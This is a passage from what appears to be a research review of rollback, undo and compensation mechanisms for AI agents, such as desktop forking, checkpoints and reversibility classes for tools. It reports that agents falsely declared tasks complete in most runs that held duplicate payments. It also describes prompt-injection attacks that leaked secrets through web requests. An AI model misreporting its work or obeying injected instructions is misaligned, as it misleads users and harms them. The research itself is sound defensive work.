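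Codex needed the user just as rarely (0.4 times per task), because its sandbox lets it change project files without asking. But it changes the real files, so there are no staged changes to discard afterwards. The count for YoloFS includes only permission requests, not the user's review of the staged changes at the end. For a task that only deletes one file, that review could easily take longer than answering a permission request.

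### TClone copies the whole desktop

YoloFS doesn't restore open programs, browser tabs or the clipboard. Huang and colleagues' TClone copies the entire live desktop and lets the agent work in the copy while the user keeps working in the original.

TClone runs the desktop in a container, together with the program that draws its windows, so the copy has its own screen, cursor and clipboard. It makes a copy, called a fork, as follows:

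1. It briefly freezes the desktop and records which programs are running, how they are related and which files they have open.
2. It creates a second container and rebuilds the same programs there.
3. It lets both desktops share the same memory and files through copy-on-write, so a change on one doesn't affect the other.
4. It unfreezes the original, and writes a lasting copy of the memory to disk in the background.

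When TClone forks a desktop, connections between programs on that desktop continue in the fork. TClone closes connections to outside servers, because a server can't safely treat two desktops as one client, and each fork must reconnect. A browser tab may therefore look the same in the fork but need to reload.

Suppose an agent has to rearrange a long presentation and isn't sure how. With TClone, it can make three forks of the user's desktop and try a different approach in each. If one goes wrong, the agent can return that fork to an earlier version or discard it without affecting the other forks or the user's desktop. TClone can promote a successful fork to replace the user's desktop, or merge selected parts of the fork into that desktop.

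Promotion suits a user who has been waiting. If they have been writing in another document in the meantime, merging is better, because replacing their desktop would presumably lose that work. TClone merges files with existing tools and can prompt a person to settle conflicts or approve changes to sensitive files. It can't merge two versions of a running program, so it uses all of the program's memory from the chosen fork.

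TClone is also designed to give each fork less access than the user has. It records which files and system calls an application needs when a person operates it, and limits the agent's fork to those. Huang and colleagues found this workable for browsers and editors. Changing system settings and installing packages require access to many places that are hard to predict, so those tasks need separate rules. Discarding a fork does not recall emails the agent has already sent from it.

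Huang and colleagues ran more than 600 tasks on TClone and measured its speed and memory use. They didn't measure whether it reduced damage or helped agents finish more tasks. The design should limit local harm, because a mistake in a discarded fork can't reach the user's files. On task completion, they point to another system, Agent Alpha, which completed more OSWorld tasks by exploring several branches and dropping the poor ones.

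### Does undo help agents finish their tasks?

The most direct evidence comes from Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, who compared agents that could go back with agents that could not. AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. The checkpoint at step *t* is a pair:

d_t = (c_t, s_t)

Here c_t is the agent's conversation up to that step, and s_t is the state of the files in its working folder. When the agent decides it is stuck, it picks an earlier step *k* and writes a note about what it has learned, such as a setting that destroys files. AgentRewind returns the files to s_k and the conversation to c_k, then adds the notes from this and any earlier rewinds to the conversation. The agent continues from there.

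*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns an agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The agent is prompted to use it when, for example, its recent actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption it now thinks is wrong.

Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent had to meet simultaneously. After a failed submission, an automatic checker described the first unmet requirement. The agent could submit any number of times, but a run ended in failure when five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The researchers compared four strategies, each with two OpenAI models, and ran every combination three times.

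| Strategy | What happens after a failed submission | Success with GPT-5.4 | Success with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent keeps repairing its current work | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with Experiences | The agent starts again from the original files, with notes on its failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Safety Review | The agent keeps repairing, and a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
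| AgentRewind | The agent keeps repairing or returns to an earlier checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With GPT-5.4, restarting with notes achieved more than half of AgentRewind's advantage over Continue, and it needs only one saved copy of the original files. The intermediate checkpoints added about another 10 percentage points. They helped more on tasks that normally take many steps. On the shortest third of tasks, AgentRewind was only slightly ahead of the best alternative.

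Restarting can fail because it discards finished work along with the mistake. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then build a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. The agent ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six broken files with valid ones. Under Continue, the agent couldn't recreate the originals exactly. With restarts, it got the files back but lost the finished library repairs each time, and it failed after 26 restarts. AgentRewind returned to the point just before the catalogue step, which recovered the six files and kept the repairs, and the agent met all ten requirements.

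When a small model reviewed actions and blocked some before they ran, GPT-5.4's success rate fell by nearly half. Some of the blocked actions were probably necessary for the task. Because the reviewer was small, this result is weak evidence about better safety checks, such as the one in Claude Code.

The researchers also took 50 failed Continue runs and gave the agent another chance from exactly the same point. When it could only go forward, it finished 8% of them. With AgentRewind, it finished 30%. They then switched off parts of AgentRewind to see what each contributed, using GPT-5.4:

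| What goes back | Success |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation, with notes | 87.8% |
| Conversation and notes, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Files, with notes, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, without notes | 51.2% |

Rolling back without restoring the files, or without giving the agent notes, gave worse results than never rolling back (62.2%). If the files stay changed, the restored conversation no longer matches what is in the folder. If the agent has no notes, it is likely to repeat the mistake. Both problems can arise in Cline and Claude Code. Each lets the user restore the conversation alone, and a full restore in either one removes the later messages that explain what failed. The user can make up for the lost messages by writing the lesson into the next prompt.

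The test favours undo in several ways. Zhuang and colleagues built the 82 tasks themselves from five existing benchmarks, and many include steps that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as deleting a column from a database. However, they checked that each task can be solved without going back. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind's lead over Continue was much smaller. AgentRewind scored 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for Continue and 70.8% for restarting.

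The checker also helped the agents by flagging their work whenever it was wrong. Agents in the public reports mostly failed to notice the harm they had done, so outside a benchmark someone has to supply that signal, for example with automatic tests or a list of changed files like YoloFS's.

The study measured task completion, not damage, although the two overlap when a task requires leaving certain files alone. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, except for the project's Git history and files that hold secrets. If an agent destroyed that history, rewinding would not bring it back.

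### Going back without a saved state

An agent often works where nobody can take a snapshot, such as on another company's website. If it opens the wrong menu or changes the wrong setting there, it has to correct the mistake by clicking and typing. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how well computer-use agents do this on tasks from OSWorld and from WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows.

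It is hard to tell whether an agent has really returned to an earlier state, because two screens can look identical while a hidden setting differs. The researchers' solution was to check whether the rest of the task still works:

1. They recorded a run in which the agent completed its task, repeated the same actions several times, and kept the run only if it succeeded every time.
2. They chose a step in that run as the target and replayed the actions up to it. A model then took some wrong actions from there.
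3. They let the agent act from this faulty state for up to 1, 3 or 10 steps.
4. They replayed the remaining actions of the original run. The agent passed if these completed the task and its recovered screen had matched the target.

In one of two conditions, the agents continued with the task without being told to go back. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rarely returned to the earlier state, and EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so less than 1% of the time. These results look worse than they are, because an agent that fixed the mistake without going back would probably have failed the test too.

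In the other condition, the agents received the target screen and an explicit instruction to return to it. Their success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The general-purpose models improved most. EvoCUA-32B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, both trained specifically to complete computer tasks, improved much less. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back. Even the best models still sometimes failed.

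To see how much perfect recovery would help, the researchers took tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed and restarted it from various earlier points in its failed runs. The agent succeeded more often when it resumed partway through than when it started over. The advantage was largest when the agent had only one or two more attempts, and shrank as the number grew towards five.

The gains were much smaller when the agents had to do the recovery themselves during ordinary OSWorld tasks. The table gives the average and spread of two runs for each model.

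| Model | Success without recovery | Success with recovery | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.27% ± 0.70 | 71.81% ± 1.51 | +1.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.76% ± 0.64 | 41.56% ± 4.14 | +2.80 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.25% ± 1.55 | 15.74% ± 0.65 | −1.51 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.88% ± 4.39 | 51.55% ± 2.54 | −3.33 |

Bang and colleagues conclude that recovery helps models that are good at it and derails those that aren't. Their results fit this pattern, but the changes are about as large as the differences between runs, so the pattern could be partly chance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of errors in long agent tasks, offers some support. It reports that the same intervention rescues some runs and disrupts others, and that choosing when to intervene raises the success rate.

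The clearest gain came from a separate set of three runs with Qwen3.5-9B, an open general-purpose model. Its success rate rose from 39.38% to 44.26% when the recovering agent saw only the history up to the target state, but only to 40.49% when the agent also saw the history of the error. AgentRewind also did worse, by about 22 percentage points, when the failed attempt stayed in the conversation.

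Agents that recovered badly tended to make one of two mistakes afterwards. Some fixed on an irrelevant detail of the restored screen. In one task, an agent had to select text and right-align it. After the recovery, the mouse pointer happened to be over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without selecting the text. Others assumed they were back where they had intended to be. One agent tried to scroll through a list of fonts that was no longer on the screen, because a terminal window was covering the document.

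## Which agent actions can no snapshot undo?

Even restoring a snapshot of the whole desktop can't recall an email the agent has sent. Some agent actions can be undone exactly, some can only be compensated for, and others are irreversible.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions that must all hold for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists.
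- Whoever does the recovery already has permission to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of every change may meet the first condition and still fail the other two.

| Agent's mistake | Record of the earlier state? | Permission to write it back? | Unseen by outsiders? | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a private file | Yes, in a snapshot | Yes | Yes | Exact restoration |
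| Sends colleagues a calendar invitation for the wrong day | Yes | Only in the user's own calendar | No | Compensation |
| Posts a password on a public forum | Yes | Yes, by deleting the post | No | None, because readers may have copied it |

The user can cancel the invitation, but a colleague may already have moved another appointment to make room for it. The user can also change the password, which stops new logins with the old one but doesn't recover data that someone has already taken.

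*Revisable by Design* (2026) uses similar groups and adds one for actions that change nothing. It also gives each task a reversibility ratio between 0 and 1, which depends only on the agent's tools and is known before the agent starts. The ratio is probably too simple, because the same action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The test methods differed between browsers, so the browser may not explain the whole difference.

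### Five classes and 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five "reversibility classes". They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call outside services.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act freely | 333 (62%) |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | Act, then tell the user | 31 (6%) |
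| R2 | Compensable at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 (3%) |
| R3 | Hard to recover, for example because another person has to help | Ask every time | 39 (7%) |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without explicit permission | 115 (21%) |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the irreversible class (R4) and only 15% are exactly restorable. However, each label describes the broadest effect a tool can have, so many uses of an R4 tool are milder. For example, one R4 tool can make any change to an SQLite database, but the researchers exactly reversed a simple update by restoring the old values they had saved. They also hand-picked the servers, so these shares may not hold for other tools.

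The calendar invitation is a borderline case because it is arguably both a message and a change that triggers a notification. The rules put any message deliberately sent to outsiders in R4, but they classify a change that merely triggers a notification by whether someone can recover the change itself.

Toolmakers rarely supply this information. MCP lets them mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world, but it has no label for whether a compensating action exists. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 98,291 tools on public servers. One publisher supplied 45% of them and filled in every label, but 47% of the remaining tools had no labels. Waghmare and Sufi compared their own classes for 481 tools with classes derived from the tools' MCP labels. The two differed for 118 tools, and for 61 of those the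 difference changed whether the agent would have to ask the user.

A program can instead check whether each call can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed one, and blocks the call if it isn't reversible enough. The tested version doesn't simulate the complete state after the action, so it could miss side effects.

### Would the classes have stopped real attacks?

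Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks and worked out where different rules would have made the agent pause to ask the user. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the data the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of these.

| When the agent has to ask | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs |
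|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before any action that writes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to reversibility class, taking earlier actions in the session into account | 29 | 1,904 |

The class-based rule caught 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule, all because of how it treats web requests, and asked only nine more questions. A web address can carry data, so an agent can leak a password just by opening a page. Once the agent has read any data, the rule treats a request to an unapproved address as a possible disclosure and puts it in R4. When web visits were counted as ordinary reads, both rules caught 18 actions. The result is therefore good evidence for checking web requests but weak evidence for the five classes as a whole.

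All the runs used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no user had to answer the approval prompts. Users who approve nearly every prompt, as Claude Code's users do, might have let many of the 29 actions through.

The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches, and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher, meaning less reversible, and six were lower. The largest disagreement was over the 31 tools that the registry lists as exactly restorable. Sufi agreed on one of them and rated 15 compensable, 10 hard to recover and five irreversible.

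Some of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who might have seen a change, and some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. A co-author's AI-assisted review can't settle which labels are correct, but it suggests that an agent should check that the three conditions hold before acting on an R1 label.

### When restoring an old copy erases new work

Restoring a file exactly can still do harm if someone has edited it since the snapshot. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the budget in a project plan at 10:00, and a colleague moves the start date from May to June at 11:00. If the user notices the wrong budget at noon and restores a snapshot from before 10:00, the budget will be corrected, but the start date will go back to May.

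| Line of the plan | Before the agent's edit | After the agent's edit | At noon | If the user restores the old copy | If the user runs a three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €20,000 | €2,000 | €2,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Start date | May | May | June | May | June |

Restoring a budget file to its state before an agent's bad edit also erases any change a colleague has made since. A three-way merge compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. It restores the old text where only the agent made a change, and keeps the current text where only the colleague did. It therefore needs a copy from just after the agent's edit as well as one from before.

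Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four small text files:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole old copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mistake removed | Mistake removed | Mistake removed |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Mistake removed, later work lost | Mistake stays, later work kept | Mistake removed, later work kept |
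| Someone edited the same line | Mistake removed, later work lost | Mistake stays, later work kept | Mistake stays, later work kept |

In the last case, the merge leaves the file alone so that a person can decide. Hermes's default rollback resembles the middle method because it skips files that have changed since the agent wrote them. The researchers made the edits one after another, so the test doesn't show what happens if a colleague is typing during the rollback. A merge also doesn't account for why someone made a change. If the colleague delayed the start because the budget looked too small, the merge restores the right budget but keeps the delay, which nobody wants.

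Undoing an agent's action in a database or Git can also remove work that someone else added later. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its earlier state but destroyed the new row. A check that only compares the result with the earlier state would count this as a success. In a Git test, a contributor made a commit after the agent did. The command to undo one commit then removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

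### How Planarian compensates for changes on remote services

An agent's user usually can't take a snapshot of another company's service, so recovery there depends on compensating actions, which offset earlier ones. *POLAR* traces the usual method to the saga, a 1987 idea from database research in which each step of a long task has a compensating action. If the task fails, the system runs those actions in reverse order. In SagaLLM, an earlier system for agents, a language model writes the compensating actions while planning the task.

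Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, instead derive each compensating action from what the agent's request actually changes. Planarian sends the agent's requests through a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the remote service. For a database, the proxy works as follows:

1. It checks whether it can make the request compensable, and rejects the request if it can't.
2. It adds one command before the request to save the old contents of the rows, and another after it to record which rows the request affected. The database carries out either all three or none.
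3. If they succeed, the proxy adds a compensating action to its log.

When Planarian takes a snapshot, it saves the agent's local files and running programs, and records the current position in the log. To roll back, it runs the compensating actions logged after that position, starting with the newest, and then restores the local files and programs.

Suppose an agent makes three changes to a car rental firm's bookings after a snapshot:

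| Agent's request | What the proxy saves | Compensating action | Order on rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move booking 17 from Monday to Tuesday | Booking 17, on Monday | Put booking 17 back on Monday | Third |
| Delete booking 17 | Booking 17, on Tuesday | Add booking 17 again, on Tuesday | Second |
| Add booking 18 | The number 18 | Delete booking 18 | First |

Planarian has to undo the newest action first. If it started with the oldest, it would try to move a booking that no longer existed, then add it back on Tuesday, which is the wrong day.

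The proxy needs hand-written rules for each kind of service, and the prototype handles only SQL, the standard database language. An email proxy that strictly followed the same rule would have to block all outgoing messages. If a service can save and restore its own versions, as some databases can, Planarian uses that feature instead.

The service also has to keep the agent's data separate from everyone else's. Guo and colleagues assume that no other customer of the service affects the data the agent reads or changes. A private test database meets this condition, but a live booking system probably doesn't. If a clerk moves booking 17 to Friday after the agent has moved it to Tuesday, restoring the saved Monday value could erase the clerk's change. Waghmare and Sufi tested a safer kind of compensation, which restored a row only if it still contained the agent's value.

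The researchers tested the proxy on 50 database tasks, where Planarian added about 3% to the completion time. They didn't report how well it handles changes made by other people.

### Where compensation fails

Some actions have no adequate compensation. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with €1,500 for a trip. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, which puts the trip €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable.

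In other cases the compensation works, but someone has already reacted to the original action. For example, an agent may withdraw an offer to a supplier who has already started ordering materials. Trofimov and Novikov call this phantom compensation. They compared six agent systems that manage side effects, and none could control such reactions.

Compensation can also cause a new loss if the agent doesn't know whether the original action took effect. An agent that sends a refund after a payment request gets no reply gives money away if the payment never went through. A refund tool can avoid this by first checking that the payment went through.

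An agent may also lack permission to undo its own action, for example if it can book a hotel but not cancel the booking. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a rule that permits an action also permits compensating for it if the conditions for the action no longer hold. The paper adds that when several agents work on the same systems, compensating for one agent's actions may require coordinating with the others.

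### Showing users what a rollback can't reverse

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, an interface for agents that click and type in ordinary apps. TaskVM shows users what a rollback will not restore. A button marked "roll back" may otherwise lead them to expect that everything will return to its earlier state.

For each item in a task, TaskVM displays the value the user wants, the value currently on screen and whether the agent must leave the item alone. If a user postpones a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a booked flight should not. TaskVM also labels each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. If the user asks for a rollback, a preview might contain these entries:

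| What the agent did | Label | What a rollback does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote text in an unsent draft | Reversible | Clears the draft |
| Told the team the wrong date | Compensable | Sends a cancellation message |
| Paid a fee to change the flight | Irreversible | Nothing; the entry is locked, with an explanation |

In an automated test, TaskVM restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two comparison agents had no restore function and never succeeded.

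Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people to supervise an agent through TaskVM and through a chat window. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat. Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times in TaskVM, and two people used it a total of four times in the chat.

Both interfaces showed recordings of the same agent runs, so the study measured people's impressions of recovery, not real recovery. Participants' own corrections were equally successful in both. Their trust in the agent rose from 4.36 to 5.54 with TaskVM, although the recorded agent performed no better. The study compared whole interfaces, so the labels may have contributed little to any of these differences.

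Higher trust helps only if the labels are right, and TaskVM relies on what appears on the screen. A booking page with the new date doesn't prove that the airline has processed a refund. The disagreements over reversibility classes show that even people with time to study a tool can find it hard to label.

### Holding messages and purchases back

If nobody can undo an action, the remaining protection is to delay it until someone or something has checked it. Designers of fault-tolerant systems have long used a related rule: before a system releases output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced that output, whatever fails later. The rule is needed because a program can return to its last checkpoint after a crash, but a cash machine can't take back money it has paid out. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call this the output commit problem in *A Survey of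 Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. The rule protects against crashes but not against bad decisions. A cash machine that follows it will still have a record after a crash that it paid out €200, even if it should have paid €20.

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an email system that also uses delay to protect against mistakes. A misconfigured email server may reject valid messages. The system tells the sender at once that delivery has failed and that it will keep trying, but typically waits four hours before sending the final rejection. During that time, an administrator can restore the server, correct the setting and deliver the message. After sending the final rejection, the system won't deliver the message, because the sender may already have acted on the rejection.

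The delay is acceptable because email often takes a while to arrive. The same delay wouldn't work for someone waiting for a mail folder to open, who sees an error immediately and decides what to do next.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole agent task. It makes file changes in a separate copy and holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox, then checks them together and either releases or discards them. For example, an agent investigating a fault might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log and prepare a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon tracks which data went into the message, so it can block the message before it is sent. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only keep a record or help with compensation.

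In 45 test tasks, an unprotected agent carried out every harmful action. Versions of existing safeguards stopped 14 of these actions beforehand, and Cordon stopped all 45. The tasks focus on risks that develop over several steps, which Cordon is designed to detect, so its perfect score may not carry over to other risks.

Purchases suit this approach because an agent can often learn the price without buying anything. In the trip example, two quotes would have shown that the total was €1,600 before the agent paid for the flight. Some sellers also offer a hold, which reserves a seat or room but expires if the buyer doesn't confirm in time. Even with holds, if the agent confirms two non-refundable bookings, the first confirmation may succeed and the second fail. To rule this out, both sellers would have to support a procedure in which neither finalizes its booking until both have prepared theirs.

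In a live conversation, such as a rent negotiation, an agent can't find out how the landlord will respond to an offer without making it, and withdrawing the offer doesn't make the landlord forget it. Holding every message until the end of the task would keep the negotiation from starting. The user can still set a maximum rent beforehand and require the agent to ask before accepting anything binding.

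## How can a rollback cause new errors?

A rollback erases the agent's record of what it did after the checkpoint, but not the external effects of those actions. The agent may then repeat a payment or reuse an approval. Restored state can also be inconsistent with state that the rollback didn't change, and restoring an old system version can bring back a security hole that had been patched.

### A payment made twice

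Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a malformed reply and crashes.
4. The harness restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer is still to be done.
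5. The agent makes up a new reference number and sends the request again. The bank has never seen this number, so it transfers another $500.

Bob now has $1,000, and both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records.

Many services try to prevent duplicate payments with idempotent requests, which have the same effect whether a program sends them once or several times. Each request carries a reference number, which the service stores with the result. If the same number arrives again, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again. An ordinary program can save the number before sending the request, or derive it from something that survives a crash, such as the invoice number, so that it sends exactly the same request after a restart.

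After a rollback, the agent's model writes the request again from scratch and loses any number it made up after the checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues add that even the setting meant to make output repeatable doesn't guarantee identical text, because of rounding differences in the graphics chips that run the model.

One test used Claude Code running Qwen3-32B, an open model, with a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without one. The checkpoint always came shortly before the irreversible action, so the test shows what happens when a crash comes at the wrong moment but doesn't measure how often that occurs.

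The researchers also found user reports of related problems in all 12 agent products they examined. For example, users reported repeated emails from CrewAI, a toolkit for building teams of agents, and repeated charges through n8n, a workflow tool. Ordinary retries, rather than restored checkpoints, caused some of these problems.

### Approvals that work again

Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a digital token that permits a single deletion. The agent deletes the data. Someone then restores the agent to a checkpoint saved after it received the token but before it deleted the data, so it has the token again and no record of having used it. If the deletion service checks only that the token is genuine, it will accept the token a second time, even for a different customer.

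In Zheng and colleagues' test, a service that kept no record of used tokens accepted both of the reused tokens it received. A service that kept its own list rejected every reused token. Two attempts are a very small sample, but a service can't recognise a used token without a record of it. The same thing has happened without an agent. A user of HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, reported that restoring a snapshot brought back a single-use token.

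A resumed workflow can also keep an approval but fail to carry out the approved action. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests of CrewAI in which a workflow paused for approval and then resumed. CrewAI kept every approval but never carried out 336 of the 672 approved actions, because it had lost the record that those steps were still waiting. After the researchers fixed that record-keeping, CrewAI carried out all 672.

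### Five kinds of mismatch

Wu and colleagues classified the ways a correctly restored checkpoint can still lead to errors. They then measured how often each kind occurred in 1,735 runs (347 tasks on each of five agent systems).

| Failure | What no longer matches | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete state | Restored state and state the checkpoint left out | A restored note records that a settings file passed its checks, but the file has gone back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
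| Inconsistent checkpoint | Two saved parts from different moments | The conversation contains passing tests, but the files date from before the fix | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | Restored state and present facts | A restored mailing list still includes an employee who has left | 11.4% |
| Divergent replay | The first attempt and its repeat | A random selection of tests finds a defect, but after the rollback another selection misses it | 67.7% |
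| Forgotten external effect | The agent's record and an action already taken | The agent creates a second access key because it has no record of the first, which stays active | 2.3% |

The second payment to Bob comes from a forgotten external effect.

The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and AgentBench, two benchmarks that include command-line work, database queries and a simulated household. In each run, the researchers restored a random checkpoint and repeated the steps that followed it. AI agents searched the logs for mismatches and confirmed them by restoring the checkpoint. The researchers checked all the results by hand and agreed with 99.5% of them.

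The failures depended heavily on what each system saves. This table gives the number of affected runs, out of 347 for each system:

| System | Incomplete state | Inconsistent checkpoint | Changed outside world | Divergent replay | Forgotten external effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 300 | 0 | 99 | 228 | 17 |
| CrewAI | 328 | 0 | 0 | 276 | 7 |
| Hermes | 254 | 240 | 44 | 220 | 11 |
| Cline | 284 | 249 | 0 | 275 | 4 |
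| E2B | 0 | 0 | 55 | 175 | 1 |

E2B had neither of the first two failures because it pauses the whole sandbox and saves its files and memory together. Nothing inside is missing, and every part dates from the same moment. But the snapshot covers only the sandbox, so if the harness keeps the conversation on another machine, restoring the sandbox could still cause both failures.

Hermes and Cline can restore files without the matching conversation, which explains their many inconsistent checkpoints. LangGraph and CrewAI save the workflow when its parts are consistent, but not the files it refers to. CrewAI had no errors from changes in the outside world. Wu and colleagues attribute this to checkpoints saved at the start of a task, before the agent had relied on any outside facts, so it isn't evidence of better protection.

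A confirmed failure means that something relevant to the task no longer matched after the rollback, not that anyone came to harm. Divergent replay counted as a failure if the repeat took a different path in a way that mattered to the task. The new path may be just as good, and after a failed attempt the user wants a different one. A different path becomes dangerous when an approval or test result from the first attempt is still treated as valid for the second.

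The percentages also describe runs that someone had already rolled back to a random point, so they don't show how often agents fail in normal use. Forgotten external effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks involved outside services. An agent that sends emails or pays invoices would probably have many more. The mismatches can be a security risk, since the researchers picked 30 confirmed failures and turned every one into a working attack.

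Some mismatches come from vague wording. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on when they were read, such as "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). If an agent saves a plan to delete all files more than a week old, the plan covers more files when someone restores it three days later. Saving the actual cutoff date avoids this.

### Recording progress before or after the action

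The payment to Bob went wrong because the crash came after the payment but before the system had recorded it. Recording the payment first only changes the error:

| Order | State after a crash between the two steps | What the restored agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, then record | Paid, but not recorded | Pays again |
| Record, then pay | Recorded, but not paid | Skips the payment |

Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows, each in two versions, one that wrote its record after the action and one that wrote it before. Thirty workflows made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 created or changed resources such as cloud servers. The researchers caused a failure between the action and the record each time, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. Neither order solved the problem, as 90 workflows failed with the record after the action and 93 with the record before it. These numbers don't measure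 how often a crash causes an error, because every crash came at the worst possible moment.

An operator can at least choose the less harmful error. A duplicate reminder email is a nuisance, so it makes sense to record the email after sending it. A missed payment may be better than a double one, because the supplier will probably ask for the money.

It is safer still to treat the action's outcome as unknown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests a practical test: stop the program after the action has succeeded but before it has recorded this, then restart it. The restarted program should do one of three things:

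- return the result it had already recorded
- bring the outside system to the same final state as a single action would
- stop and report that it can't tell what happened.

*Nexus* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a six-stage task. The researchers stopped the agent just after an outside service had completed the third stage. Without a log, the restarted agent repeated three stages in each of six runs. With a log and a guard, the task stopped at the stage whose outcome was uncertain until the caller asked for a retry. Someone still had to decide whether a retry was safe, because a log can't show whether an unrecorded action took effect.

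### Keeping the same request identifier

If every attempt carries the same identifier, the service can recognise a repeat even when the agent can't. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in simulated services where requests got lost, arrived late or arrived twice. When all the services accepted identifiers, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. When the first request arrived late, agents retried with the original identifier 432 times and caused no duplicates.

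Checking whether the first request worked is less reliable. If the request is still on its way, the check finds nothing and the agent sends it again. The strongest models caused duplicates in 56% of these cases. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so users would often not have learned about the duplicate from the agent.

Models don't always keep the right identifier, though. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid identifier and a second, invalid one. Luna retried with the valid one in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, used the valid one every time.

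In a 17-case pilot in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), a small open model did worse. When it rewrote failed code, it gave the same operation a new identifier, so the identifiers did not measurably reduce harm.

In all three studies, the agent could still see its first attempt. After a rollback it can't, so restored agents will probably do worse than these results suggest. It is safer for the harness to create the identifier and store it where a rollback can't remove it. In the example, the harness could create the reference number when the user approves the payment, before saving the checkpoint. The bank would then recognise the second request as a repeat.

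Identifiers can't prevent duplicate actions if the service doesn't accept them or has already deleted the old ones. The simulated services in Liu and colleagues' study guaranteed storage of an identifier for 24 hours. Under a limit like that, an agent restored to a week-old checkpoint could still pay twice.

A harness could also compute the identifier from the request's contents, such as the recipient and the amount. Trofimov and Novikov examined this using recorded runs in a simulated set of everyday apps, mostly a shopping app. In 143 cases, the agent's code had failed after making some of its changes, and the agent had rewritten the code and carried on without a rollback. In 30 of these cases, what it did next was harmful:

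| Harm | Cases | Cases in which the contents would have identified every harmful change |
|---|---|---|
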